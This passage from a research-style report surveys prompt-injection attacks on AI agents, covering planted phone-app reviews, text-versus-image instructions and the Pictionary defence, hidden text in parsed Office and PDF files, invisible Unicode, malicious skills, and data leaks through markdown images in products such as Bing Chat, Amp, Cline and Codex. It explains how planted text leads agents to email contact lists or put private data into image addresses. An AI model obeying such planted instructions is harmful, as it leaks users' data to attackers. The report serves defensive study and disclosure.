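Adding a warning to the agents' standing instructions lowered the success rate for some combinations of model and site and raised it for others. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current products.

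### Planted reviews and comments on phone screens

*MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which shares only its name with the work on adverts, tested phone agents against attacks that people are less likely to notice than a pop-up telling an assistant to upload a bank statement. The attacker could write only where any user of an app can, such as in reviews, comments and profiles.

The researchers started with 96 screenshots from ten apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp and TikTok. Their software found the places that users can fill, wrote text for each to suit its surroundings, and had an image model draw the text in the app's style. It rejected texts that read like obvious commands. This produced 1,111 altered screenshots. Each agent received one screenshot and a harmless task, and had to choose a single action such as a tap or a swipe. The attack succeeded if the agent chose the attacker's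 action instead of the one the task required.

Attack success rates for the five models ranged from 23.0 per cent for Qwen3-VL-32B to 30.2 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Rates varied more by app, averaging 43 per cent on Amazon and 20 per cent on TikTok, and most by the attacker's goal. Some lures, such as those meant to make an agent wait, swipe or open an outside link, worked in up to 88 per cent of cases. Attempts to make it tap something else, follow an account or grant a permission worked in 17 to 26 per cent.

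These rates probably overstate the effect of the planted text. Guo and colleagues did not run the same tasks on the unaltered screenshots, so they cannot separate successful attacks from ordinary mistakes. They also wrote each task so that at least one place open to users was a plausible alternative target, which could make wrong taps there more likely even without an attack. The models are small or old by current standards. Each test ended after one action, so a wrong swipe counted as much as a granted permission, even though an agent could easily recover from the swipe.

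The study's finding about detection is more robust. Neither people nor software can pick out the dangerous screenshots by how fake they look, because a screenshot's realism was unrelated to whether the attack succeeded (a correlation of −0.03 on a sample of 200). A model asked to identify altered screenshots flagged 59 per cent of them, but also 36 per cent of the genuine ones, so an agent using it as a filter would stop at about a third of normal screens.

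### Results by environment in system cards

Developers test newer models themselves and publish the results in system cards, the long reports that accompany a release. Anthropic tests prompt injection separately for coding, tool use, computer use and browsing. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these attack success rates:

| Model | Computer use, single attempt | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, with safeguards |
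|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0–14.4% | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8–20.0% | 80.4% | 7.4% |

The ranges cover runs with and without extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts. On computer use, attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded 40 to 50 times less often than attacks on Opus 4.6. In the browser, safeguards outside the model cut the attack success rate for Opus 4.6 from 80.4 to 7.4 per cent.

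The table can't show whether screenshots are safer than web pages. The computer-use column counts single attempts, but the summary doesn't say what the browser columns count. The tasks and attacks also differ. Results can depend heavily on the test, as with Opus 4.6, which resisted nearly every email and Gist attack in LivePI.

Anthropic's later cards show further gains. The firm Digital Applied (2026) cites a coding test from the June card in which an attacker adapted to the model's responses and had 200 attempts per scenario. The attacker succeeded 0.41 per cent of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09 per cent against Claude Opus 4.8. In the same card, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had improved most in its resistance to prompt injection, across coding, computer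 use and browsing.

Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, in a setup closer to the finished product than to the model alone. The setup included an earlier model that can answer in place of Fable 5.1 when a classifier blocks a request. On an external benchmark, Fable 5.1 was the company's most resistant model up to then. The November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to the contents list of Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

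An agent's environment does not always determine the format of its input. A computer-use agent reads mainly screenshots, but a browser agent may receive a page as an image, text or both. To isolate the effect of format, researchers have to keep the words the same and change only how the model receives them.

### The same instruction as text and as an image

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) found that models follow an instruction less readily when it arrives as an image.

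The first test used 21 pairs of harmless instructions in which following one rules out following the other, such as answering in French or in German. When a model received only one instruction, it nearly always complied, whether the instruction was text or a picture of text. The models could therefore read the pictures and act on them.

Then each of six models received both instructions of a pair at once, one as text and one as an image. The researchers swapped which instruction was in which format, varied the order and ran everything five times, for a total of 420 queries per model. All six models followed the text instruction more often than the image instruction. The ratio was about 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 300 for Kimi-K2.6. The ratio of 300 is imprecise because it means that Kimi-K2.6 followed the image instruction only about once in 420 queries, so one or two different answers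 would have changed it greatly.

Zhang and colleagues used this preference to build a defence called Pictionary. The user's request and the developer's instructions stay as text. Before the model reads anything from outside, the software draws it as an image, in black letters on a white background, without removing or rewriting any of it. The software converts every tool result because it usually can't tell which ones an attacker might have written.

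They tested the defence on ten models with seven fixed attack templates. One benchmark, DirectInject, hides an instruction in a document that the user supplies, and counts any call to the attacker's chosen tool as a success. The other, AgentDojo, hides it in a tool result that an agent reads during a longer task, and requires the agent to achieve the attacker's exact goal. The table gives the attack success rate with text first, then with images:

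| Model | DirectInject | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% → 0% | 1.5% → 0.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0% | 0.8% → 0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3% → 0% | 14.6% → 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% → 0% | 29.2% → 7.7% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4% → 58.9% | 60.8% → 22.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% → 7.1% | 50.8% → 12.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% → 64.3% | 32.3% → 23.8% |
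| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% → 55.4% | 83.1% → 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% → 46.4% | 90.0% → 49.2% |

The defence never raised the attack success rate and lowered it wherever it had been above zero, though the size of the drop depended on the model. It stopped every DirectInject attack on GPT-5.4 mini, but more than half still worked against Grok 4.3, Qwen3.6-plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A model might also fail to carry out an attack because it misreads the image, for instance by copying an account number incorrectly. To check this, the researchers counted AgentDojo attempts with wrong details as successes. The success rate of image attacks rose by at most 6.2 percentage points and remained well below that of text attacks for most models, so misreading explains only a small part of the difference.

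Converting the DirectInject documents to speech also lowered the attack success rate, from 27.3 to 1.3 per cent on GPT-Audio-Mini and from 50.5 to 15.8 per cent on Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. Text therefore seems to have a special status for these models, which would explain why instructions are less effective as images or speech.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Testing a defence only against fixed templates makes it look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. Zhang and colleagues therefore used three stronger methods. They trained a small model to write short additions to an attack, had an AI agent propose, test and revise whole attacks, and paid seven specialists about $20,000 to attack four models for 144 hours in total. The specialists could see each model's answers and tool calls. They submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked on at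 least one model as text or as an image.

The researchers then pooled the attacks from all three methods and tried each one on six models in AgentDojo's banking tasks. They counted each pairing of a task and an attacker's goal as a success for the attacker if any attack in the pool achieved the goal during the task.

| Model | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
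| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 97.8% |

This test is much harder than the templates, and the defence's benefit varies more between models. It helped Claude Haiku 4.5 most, but the researchers had told that model to act without asking for clarification. In their reported trials under its default instructions, no attack succeeded, often because the model put off payments when it lacked details. The test has only about 45 combinations, so the improvement for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 is about one case each. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was almost as vulnerable with the defence as without it.

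The defence works partly because attackers wrote their attacks for text. On DirectInject, the trained attack model succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 92.9 per cent of cases with text, but the same attacks succeeded in 14.3 per cent when drawn as images. When trained directly against images, the attack model succeeded in 56.1 per cent. Attackers would have a reason to train this way if the defence became common, so the pooled results are a better guide to its long-term value than the ten-model table.

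### The cost of reading everything as pictures

Zhang and colleagues also measured whether the defence made agents worse at their normal work. On customer-service tasks, reading every tool result as an image lowered three models' success rates by only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points.

Coding was harder. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, Kimi-K2.6 fixed 65 with either format, but GPT-5.4 mini dropped from 66 to 56 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66 to 57. To edit a file, the agent has to exactly quote the lines it wants to replace, so one misread character can spoil an otherwise correct fix. The agent can also misread identifiers and structured data, and may then confidently give a wrong answer that nobody notices.

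In a test with long tool results, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 90 per cent of the tasks when it received the results as text, but 14 per cent when the software put each result into one tall image, often because Anthropic's service rejected images of that height. After the researchers split the results into pages, it completed 99 per cent. Images also cost more to process than the text they replace, though the total bill at most doubled in the researchers' measurements.

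These drawbacks look modest for an assistant that answers customers or reads email, but a developer may not accept a drop of nine or ten points in a coding agent, particularly if the model already resists most attacks.

### Why models give text more authority

Zhang and colleagues think the preference comes from training. A model first learns to continue text, and developers then teach it to follow instructions using examples that are almost all text. Images appear in training mainly as things to describe or answer questions about. The model therefore learns to treat a sentence in the text as a possible instruction and a sentence in a picture as part of the picture.

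If so, training a model to follow instructions should widen the gap between text and images. The researchers compared four openly published models before and after that training. For Qwen3.5-9B, the attack success rate rose from 2.4 to 69.0 per cent with text, but only from 0 to 4.8 per cent with images. For InternVL3.5-1B, it rose from 14.3 to 90.5 per cent with text and stayed at 0 with images.

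The other two models fit this pattern less well. Qwen3.5-0.8B became more vulnerable in both formats, by 17 points with text and 12 with images. InternVL3.5-38B started with a large gap between text (50.0 per cent) and images (2.4 per cent), and the later training barely changed it. Something besides instruction training must have produced that gap.

To test the effect of training more directly, the researchers trained three models to follow harmless instructions drawn as images. The training data contained no attacks, but image attacks on these models succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often afterwards. This is good evidence that training affects how much authority models give to instructions in images, even if it isn't the only cause.

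It also means the protection could disappear. A developer who trains a model to operate a screen, or to follow a photographed recipe or a handwritten note, may also teach it that pictures can contain instructions. Zhang and colleagues expect a much smaller gap in models with such training, which computer-use agents need.

### How images can be both weaker and dangerous

Zhang and colleagues compared the same words as text and as images and found that models follow them less often in images. This is consistent with the earlier studies. Cao and colleagues and Guo and colleagues tested whether an image can carry an attack at all, without a matching text version, and found that it can. The ten-model table supports both findings. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, rendering AgentDojo's tool results as images halved the attack success rate to 41.5 per cent, which is still higher than any overall rate in the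 phone study.

An attacker may also deliver an instruction in one format and the model read it in another. If Comet did run text recognition on screenshots, its model received the hidden words as text, with the same authority as any other text. The browser agents in VPI-Bench could read the planted instruction in the page's HTML. Neither case shows much about how models treat images, though the harm to the user would be the same.

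The phone study also differs in that its planted reviews and comments were lures, because the researchers had removed texts that sounded like commands. A model that refuses orders from a picture may still believe what the picture shows. An agent cannot treat the whole screenshot as material to describe, because it has to act on some of what it sees, such as a button or a loading notice.

Filters can also reverse the order of risk. On AgentDojo, image attacks on GPT-5.4 mini succeeded about a quarter as often as text attacks. If a product's filter inspects only text and stops more than about three quarters of the text attacks that would have worked, image attacks will succeed more often than text attacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the threshold is one half. Pictionary doesn't create this problem, because its software has the original text and can filter it before drawing the image.

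Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their defence stops attacks delivered as images. The defence converts input into images, so it leaves screenshots, scanned documents and photographs unchanged. An agent that works from screenshots therefore has only whatever resistance its model has to instructions in images, and any further protection has to come from checks on what the agent does next.

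## Instructions in files, metadata and invisible characters

A screenshot shows a model roughly what a person would see, but most documents reach the model through a parser, a program that extracts the file's text. The extracted text often differs from what the user sees in Word, Excel or a PDF viewer. A user can therefore read a whole document and upload it in good faith without seeing an instruction it contains. In the case of Atlassian's assistant Rovo, for example, the entry point was an uploaded file.

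### What a parser passes on

A Word, Excel or PowerPoint file is a compressed package of smaller files. One of them contains the main text, and others contain comments, footers, styles, speaker notes and properties such as the author's name. Office follows many rules to decide what to display. Parsers follow only some of these rules, and which ones they follow varies by parser.

*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) compared ten widely used parsers with the default view in Office. Li placed a unique marker in each location that can hold text and searched the parsers' output for the markers. In 19 kinds of location, at least one parser passed on text that a person would not see, such as hidden rows, speaker notes or image descriptions. In another 12, at least one parser dropped text that a person would see, such as a footer. Every parser differed from the Office view in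 at least one location.

Even visible content can change when a file is parsed. For example, Excel can display a stored value of 1,000,000 as 1,000 to show a budget in thousands. Six of the seven spreadsheet parsers returned the stored value instead of the displayed one.

Rejecting every file with hidden content isn't practical, because many ordinary documents contain some. In Li's sample of 2,229 real files, 71 per cent of the presentations had speaker notes, 7 per cent of the Word documents had hidden text, and 6 per cent of the spreadsheets had a hidden sheet.

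PDFs have a similar problem, which *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes as a mismatch between how a document looks and the text that software extracts. A platform can avoid the mismatch by converting each page to an image and reading that. According to *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026), text that only a parser would pick up then cannot enter the context directly. But with text recognition, this method took over 20 seconds per PDF on average, compared with less than 0.3 seconds for a scanner that inspects the file's structure. For Office files, according to Li, extracting text costs about a hundredth as much as having a model read page images, which helps explain why most products extract text. Reading images also doesn't keep out text that is faint but still visible, as in the Comet demonstration.

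### False facts without an instruction

A file can mislead a model without containing any instructions. Li made five documents whose extracted text misstated what the page showed, for instance by giving a different total, and tested them on four chat assistants and four coding agents in October 2026. In 64 per cent of 400 trials, the product adopted the false reading and did not mention a discrepancy. A filter that looks for planted instructions would not have caught these documents, because they contained none.

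Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) got similar results in *Beyond the Editing Canvas* with 210 documents based on financial reports. Each contained a false statement or figure that Office does not display but at least one parser extracts. Four services that accept Office files through an API repeated the planted falsehood in 48 to 76 per cent of trials. None produced it in 840 trials with clean versions of the same documents.

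How a file reached the model mattered more than which model read it. Li's documents misled Claude's chat assistant in 80 per cent of trials and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in 24 per cent. They misled Gemini's chat assistant in 100 per cent of trials and Google's coding agent, Antigravity, in 22 per cent. Both coding agents unpacked the files and inspected their parts. When Li gave the extracted text directly to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, all three adopted the false reading every time. Liu and colleagues tested three Claude models of different strength with the same document software, and all three repeated planted facts from the same 16 of 21 kinds of hiding place.

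A stronger model helps little here because it still receives only the parser's version of the text. The missing control is a check that compares the extracted text with what Office displays. Li built one that works out most of the displayed text from the file's formatting rules in about half a millisecond. Where the order of text depends on the layout, as on most slides, it needs a slower method that takes about 12 seconds per document. The check corrected all five test documents and raised a false alarm on 5 of 193 harmless files.

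A user who compares the answer with the open document would notice many of these errors. The danger is greater when one person approves the file and another acts on the model's answer, or when the agent copies the false figure into a new file. A developer who switches to a parser that misses less text may also let in more hidden text. Liu and colleagues found that the two parsers with the widest coverage picked up planted text from 17 and 16 of the 21 hiding places.

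### Sixteen channels in DeepSeek Harness

Li and Liu's group studied false facts. The broadest comparison of file channels for planted instructions comes from Zhuque Lab, Tencent's security team. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 channels in August 2026, each once as plain text and once as a real file.

DeepSeek Harness is open-source software for building agents. It provides the loop, tools and session log around a model, and DeepSeek still calls it a developer preview. The researchers kept its real loop but supplied their own tools. Six tools returned content with a planted instruction. Eight others, such as those for sending email or transferring money, only recorded what the agent tried to do.

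The attacker had 35 goals. For 32 of them, the agent had to use one of the recording tools with the right details, such as a particular recipient. For the other three, it only had to write a harmless test string in its answer. The researchers phrased each goal in 13 ways, so the number of runs was

16 channels × 2 formats × 35 goals × 13 phrasings = 14,560.

In text mode, the agent received a text imitation of the channel, such as the contents of a calendar entry. In file mode, the researchers built an actual calendar file and extracted the text from it, so the result also depended on how the file was parsed.

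All runs used one small model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with no extra protection, according to Tencent Zhuque Lab's *A.I.G Red Team's DeepSeek Harness test* (2026). DeepSeek Harness lets developers add rules that block a tool call before it runs, and Ying and colleagues make clear that they did not find those rules faulty. A stronger model or a few blocking rules could therefore change the rates a great deal. DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* warns that the agent may carry out commands embedded in content even when they conflict with its task, and it recommends human approval for any operation with significant effects.

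A program and a language model each assessed every run. The program checked fixed rules, such as whether the agent called the right tool with the right recipient, while the language model read the whole record. They gave similar rates of full success, at 5.6 and 5.3 per cent, but their rates of partial success, where the planted text changed the agent's behaviour without reaching the goal, were 2.0 and 7.3 per cent. If partial successes are counted, the attacks affected 7.6 per cent of runs by the program's assessment and 12.6 per cent by the language model's.

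The table gives full successes according to the rule-based judge, with 455 runs behind each figure:

| Channel | As text | As a file |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Unicode | 0.0% | 25.5% |
| Skills | 14.3% | 16.0% |
| Translation | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| Document | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| Spreadsheet | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Web page | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Calendar event | 7.7% | 4.2% |
| Structured data | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Transaction record | 2.0% | 4.0% |
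| Code comment | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Email headers | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| PDF metadata | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| Markdown | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| Configuration file | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| Log file | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Chat message | 9.5% | 1.3% |

Overall, attacks succeeded more often through files (6.2 per cent) than through text (5.1 per cent), but hidden Unicode accounts for the whole difference. Without that channel, the averages are 4.9 per cent for files and 5.4 per cent for text. The study is therefore poor evidence that files in general are more dangerous than text.

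The text version worked better than the file version in five channels: chat messages, calendar events, PDF metadata, configuration files and web pages. Ying and colleagues don't explain the large gap for chat, which had 43 successes as text and 6 as a file. Perhaps the extraction step dropped part of the planted text or placed it in a field that looked less like a message. The gap for web pages, 23 successes against 20, is too small to mean anything. Phrasing also mattered, with the most effective of the 13 versions succeeding in 16.6 per cent of text runs and the least effective in 0.2 per cent.

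LivePI attributes the success of every group-chat attack to OpenClaw's role label. The low rates for chat in the Tencent test also fit that explanation, because the agent there received chat messages as tool results. However, the models and attacks also differed between the two tests.

### Invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes some characters with no visible shape. Some of these control how neighbouring letters join, and others are left over from an abandoned feature. An attacker can use them to hide a message in an ordinary sentence. A person reading the sentence won't see the message, but the model receives it along with the rest of the text.

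This channel produced the most extreme result in the Tencent study. No attacks succeeded as text, but 116 of 455 succeeded as a file. Ying and colleagues attribute the difference to how the file represents characters and how the software extracts them, but they don't identify which step is responsible.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) suggests that models rarely follow invisible instructions without help. Graves asked five models trivia questions that contained an invisible instruction to give a different answer. Without help, the models followed it in at most 1.1 per cent of cases. With a tool for running code, the rate was between 0 and 11 per cent. It approached 100 per cent for the most susceptible models only when Graves also told them how to find or decode the message. An attacker who controls only a document normally can't give the model such help.

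The 0 per cent for text in the Tencent study fits these results. In file mode, the extraction may have turned the invisible characters into readable text, so the model didn't have to decode them. The agent probably could not have decoded them by running code, because the test's command tool recorded calls without running them. But readable text alone would not explain why attacks through this channel succeeded so much more often than those through ordinary documents. The 25.5 per cent also comes from the rule-based judge alone, and the language-model judge might have given a lower figure. For one phrasing that disguises the instruction, the rule-based judge counted 13.6 per cent of runs as successes, while the language-model judge counted only about 9 per cent.

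The obvious control is a filter that removes invisible characters, or makes them visible, before the model reads the text. Graves warns against removing all of them, because some Indian scripts and many emoji need them.

Developers disagree about whether this is their responsibility. In 2025, Viktor Markopoulos of the security firm FireTail showed that Google's Gemini read invisible text in emails when summarising them. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that Google called this social engineering, meaning an attempt to trick the user, and said it would not fix it. Google's view has some merit if the only result is a misleading summary, since the user still has to act on it, but the user can't see the hidden text to check it. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that FireTail found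 the same weakness in Grok and DeepSeek, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted. But Claude models were among the most susceptible in Graves's tests once they had a code tool and hints, so resistance in one setup is weak evidence of resistance in another.

### Skills

A skill is a folder of written instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent loads when it needs them for a task such as filling in a form. People share skills through online marketplaces. *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt* (2025) explains that the agent reads each skill's name and description when it starts and opens the rest later. The descriptions of all installed skills, even those the agent never uses, enter the system prompt before the user asks for anything, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

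In the Tencent study, skills had by far the highest success rate as text and the second highest as files. The gap between 14.3 and 16.0 per cent is only eight runs, so the format made little difference. For runs in which the agent loaded a skill, the two judges gave similar rates, with 15.2 per cent from the rule-based judge and 13.7 per cent from the language model. In one run, a skill for summarising PDFs contained a planted record, and the agent then used the email tool to try to send out a contact list. Nothing left the machine because the tool was a simulation. The missing control was an approval step or a blocking rule before the email tool.

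The higher rate is unsurprising, because an agent has reason to distrust an order in a spreadsheet but loads a skill in order to follow it. A filter that looks for instructions in data is no use here, because a skill consists of instructions. The benchmark *Skill-Inject* (2026) separates 30 clearly harmful instructions from 41 that may be legitimate in one setting and harmful in another. For example, an instruction to upload a backup could be routine or could be theft, depending on who owns the destination.

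Malicious skills are already in circulation. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that the security company ESET analysed about 900,000 skills and classed more than 3,000, or about one in 300, as malicious and another 25,000 or so as suspicious. *Technical Report* (2026) gives a much higher figure, 13.4 per cent, but this covers all skills with at least one critical security issue, including carelessly written ones. None of these figures measures how many agents carried out a malicious instruction.

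Reading a skill before installing it helps, and DeepSeek advises users to install only reviewed skills from trusted sources. But the files can be long, and VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), based on 35,878 skills, reports that some malicious skills hide their instructions from reviewers. A skill can also point the agent to instructions stored elsewhere, which may change after the review. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites a survey in which 17,822 of 142,836 published skills relied on untrusted outside sources.

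### Writing a string and using a tool

In the Tencent study, the attack's success also depended on what the attacker wanted from the agent. According to the language-model judge, the attack succeeded in 35.7 per cent of runs when the model only had to write the test string, but in 2.5 per cent when the agent had to use a tool. The three writing goals made up less than 9 per cent of the runs but more than half of the full successes, so the overall rate of 5.3 per cent describes neither kind of goal well.

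If planted text influences what a model writes much more easily than how it uses tools, a chat window that automatically fetches images may be a more dangerous output channel than an email tool with access to the same data, because the window can leak data through written output alone.

The 35.7 per cent does not measure how often such a theft would work. The model only had to copy a harmless string supplied in the planted text, so it had little reason to refuse. To steal data, an attacker needs the model to find private information, reproduce it accurately and put it into a web address on an unfamiliar site. The model may refuse at any step, and the window may not load the image. The comparison with tools is also uneven, because the tool goals required a potentially harmful action with the correct recipient, account or address.

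In one respect, the test was harder than stealing data would be, because the string had to dominate the answer. The rule-based judge counted a string that the model only quoted or discussed as a partial success at most. Someone stealing data would prefer an otherwise normal answer, which the user is less likely to question. To separate these effects, researchers would have to use the same private data in both cases and change only the channel through which it leaves.

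The 2.5 per cent figure is also not typical of every channel. Each figure in the channel table covers 39 runs with writing goals and 416 with tool goals. Hidden Unicode files succeeded in 116 runs, so even if all 39 writing runs were among them, at least 77 of the 416 tool runs succeeded, or 18.5 per cent. An approval step before each sensitive tool call could have stopped those tool actions, but it would not have stopped the model from writing the test string, which takes no tool call.

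## Images in the agent's answer as a way out for data

In Tencent's test of DeepSeek Harness, planted text influenced what the model wrote far more often than it got the agent to use a tool. The model only has to write text to leak data through an image.

### From a written answer to a web request

A model that follows a planted instruction can add an image to its answer and put private data from the context into the image's URL. When the chat window automatically loads the image, it sends the data to the attacker's server.

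The last step needs no tool call, so no approval prompt appears. A sandbox around the agent's commands makes no difference either, because the user's browser or desktop app sends the request. According to a GitHub issue report for AI DIAL, chat software that organisations can run themselves, even an agent without any network tool can leak data this way. The proposed fix is a filter that removes external image addresses before they reach the browser.

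The user doesn't have to click, and there is little to notice. If the server returns no picture, the answer may contain a broken image. PromptArmor's *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack on HuggingChat, a chat app from the AI company Hugging Face, in which the server returned a one-pixel picture. In a demonstration from the security firm Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*, no picture appeared, but the request still went out.

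How much the attacker can take depends on what is in the model's context. A simple chatbot can leak the conversation and any uploaded files. An agent that can open files or read email may first collect more data, and that step does use a tool. Requiring approval for file access therefore limits what an attacker can steal but doesn't protect data already in the context.

Loading an image can reveal the user's IP address and some details about the browser, even when the image's address contains no private data. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that Permiso Security had found ChatGPT automatically loading images from web pages it had summarised. This leak is much smaller than one that carries text from the conversation, because the attacker writes the image addresses in advance. Permiso was more concerned about phishing, because the same flaw let a web page place fake security alerts and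 QR codes inside ChatGPT's answer.

### The first reports

Roman Samoilenko published an attack of this kind on ChatGPT in April 2023. Willison (2023) explains in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* that a website added instructions to text that a visitor copied, and the visitor then pasted them into ChatGPT without noticing them. Rehberger reported the image flaw to OpenAI in the same year. The company had no bug bounty programme in early 2023, so he had to use email, and he recalls on Embrace The Red that there was "little traction or appetite to fix the problem".

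OpenAI introduced a partial fix in December 2023. Before displaying an image, ChatGPT's web page checked with an OpenAI service that the image's address was safe. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called this fix half-baked. The iPhone app did not yet have the check, and he expected attackers to find ways to get data past it. He would have preferred a ban on loading images from outside sites.

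Microsoft's fix for Bing Chat was closer to such a ban. Bing Chat could read the user's open web page, so an attacker could plant the instruction in a comment or an advertisement there. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes a demonstration in which the image appeared two turns after the model had read the instruction. The image's address contained a summary of the page and the conversation, including a secret from elsewhere on the page. A user would have had little reason to connect the image with the comment.

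Rehberger reported the flaw on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had fixed it. He later dated the fix to May, so Microsoft may have changed the product before telling him. The new content security policy allowed images from only four of Microsoft's own addresses, so that Bing Chat could still show pictures it had created. Rehberger worked this out from outside the company, and he notes that Microsoft may have made other changes.

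The same flaw kept appearing in new products. In June 2024, Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* listed ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM as earlier examples. GitHub fixed the flaw in its coding assistant by blocking images from untrusted domains.

Two months later, Rehberger demonstrated the flaw in Google AI Studio, a site for trying out Google's models. He uploaded a set of employee reviews, one of which contained a planted instruction. The model then leaked summaries of the files. An employee who could write one review could have obtained information from the others. Willison (2024), in *Google AI Studio data exfiltration demo*, added that AI Studio was then the only place to try Google's newest model, so people were more likely to be using it on real data.

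By June 2025, when Aim Security's EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot became public, Willison (2025) had seen related attacks in a dozen products.

### Coding tools

A coding agent can often read a developer's whole project, including files with passwords and API keys (codes that give a program access to a paid or private service). It also reads a lot of text written by strangers, such as documentation and other people's code. Several coding agents have displayed images from outside sources in their chat panels.

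An attacker could make Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, leak data through images in its answers. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code* describes two demonstrations, one with the planted instruction on a website and one with it in a code comment. In the second, Amp searched the project for secrets and then leaked them through an image. The model had refused more direct attempts to read and leak sensitive information, but Rehberger found a wording that worked. Sourcegraph fixed the flaw soon after he reported it on 14 June 2025.

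Rehberger reported the same fault in Cline, an open-source agent with more than two million downloads, on 29 May 2025 and got no answer. After 35 days, somebody opened a public ticket to complain that nobody was reading the security reports, and the project closed it the same day. The flaw was still open more than 90 days after the report, and Rehberger published it in Embrace The Red's *Cline* without the core of the attack text. Cline was vulnerable because it did not restrict which sites its chat panel could load images from.

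The developers of Continue, an assistant for the code editor Visual Studio Code, fixed their product a day after a report from the security firm VerSprite. According to VerSprite's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Continue*, the tool now asks the user before it loads an outside image, and it restricts access to certain files. Before the fix, an instruction in a local file or on a web page could make the agent leak data through an image in its answer. The instruction in a local file needed no approval, but the one on a web page worked only if the user let the agent open the page.

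Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors, restricts the inbound side instead. Version 1.71.0 turns off AI features in workspaces that the user has not marked as trusted, which blocks the documented attack, according to Eclipse Foundation's *[Eclipse Theia] Data Exfiltration via Markdown Image Rendering in AI Chat*. This keeps the agent from reading a stranger's project, but it gives no protection if a trusted project contains a planted instruction.

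OpenAI's Codex had this flaw as recently as spring 2026, after OpenAI extended it from coding to everyday office tasks. In PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data*, a user asked Codex to sort through an inbox that contained a hostile message. Codex then leaked the full text of other emails, including legal correspondence and financial plans, through an image in its answer. The user had approved nothing beyond the original request and could not see the emails as Codex read them. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 21 April 2026, and OpenAI has since fixed it.

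*CVE-2026-14898* (CVE Program, 2026), OpenAI's entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, describes the same fault in the Codex app for Mac. The app fetched remote images automatically, and the fix stops it from loading any that the model refers to in markdown. OpenAI knew of no real attacks. The entry credits two reporters, neither of them PromptArmor, so at least three parties may have found the problem independently.

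These cases do not show how common the fault is among coding tools, because researchers rarely write about products that resisted attack. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents and stole data from four without any user approval, but that result is not specific to images.

### Other chat software, and the log viewer

In PromptArmor's attack on HuggingChat, a user uploaded confidential quarterly figures and then added a web page of customer reviews to the same conversation. Hidden text on the page got the model to put the figures into an image address. PromptArmor told Hugging Face on 1 December 2025, received no reply and published the case. It recommends a strict content security policy and a warning that shows the full address before the app loads an outside image.

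Blocking an image in one window may not be enough if another window displays the same answer. OpenAI keeps logs for companies that build products on its models, and their developers can read these logs on its website. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes an attack on a mock tool of the kind banks might use to check customers' identities. The tool recognised an answer with a malicious image and refused to display it. But when a developer opened the log to investigate, OpenAI's log viewer rendered the markdown image, and the developer's browser sent the customer's passport and financial details to the attacker.

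The control in the bank's tool worked, and by flagging the answer it made a human review more likely. The log viewer lacked a similar restriction. PromptArmor found the same weakness in several of OpenAI's preview and testing pages. After the researchers published the case, OpenAI confirmed the vulnerability and, in January 2026, said a fix was under way.

### Diagrams that load pictures

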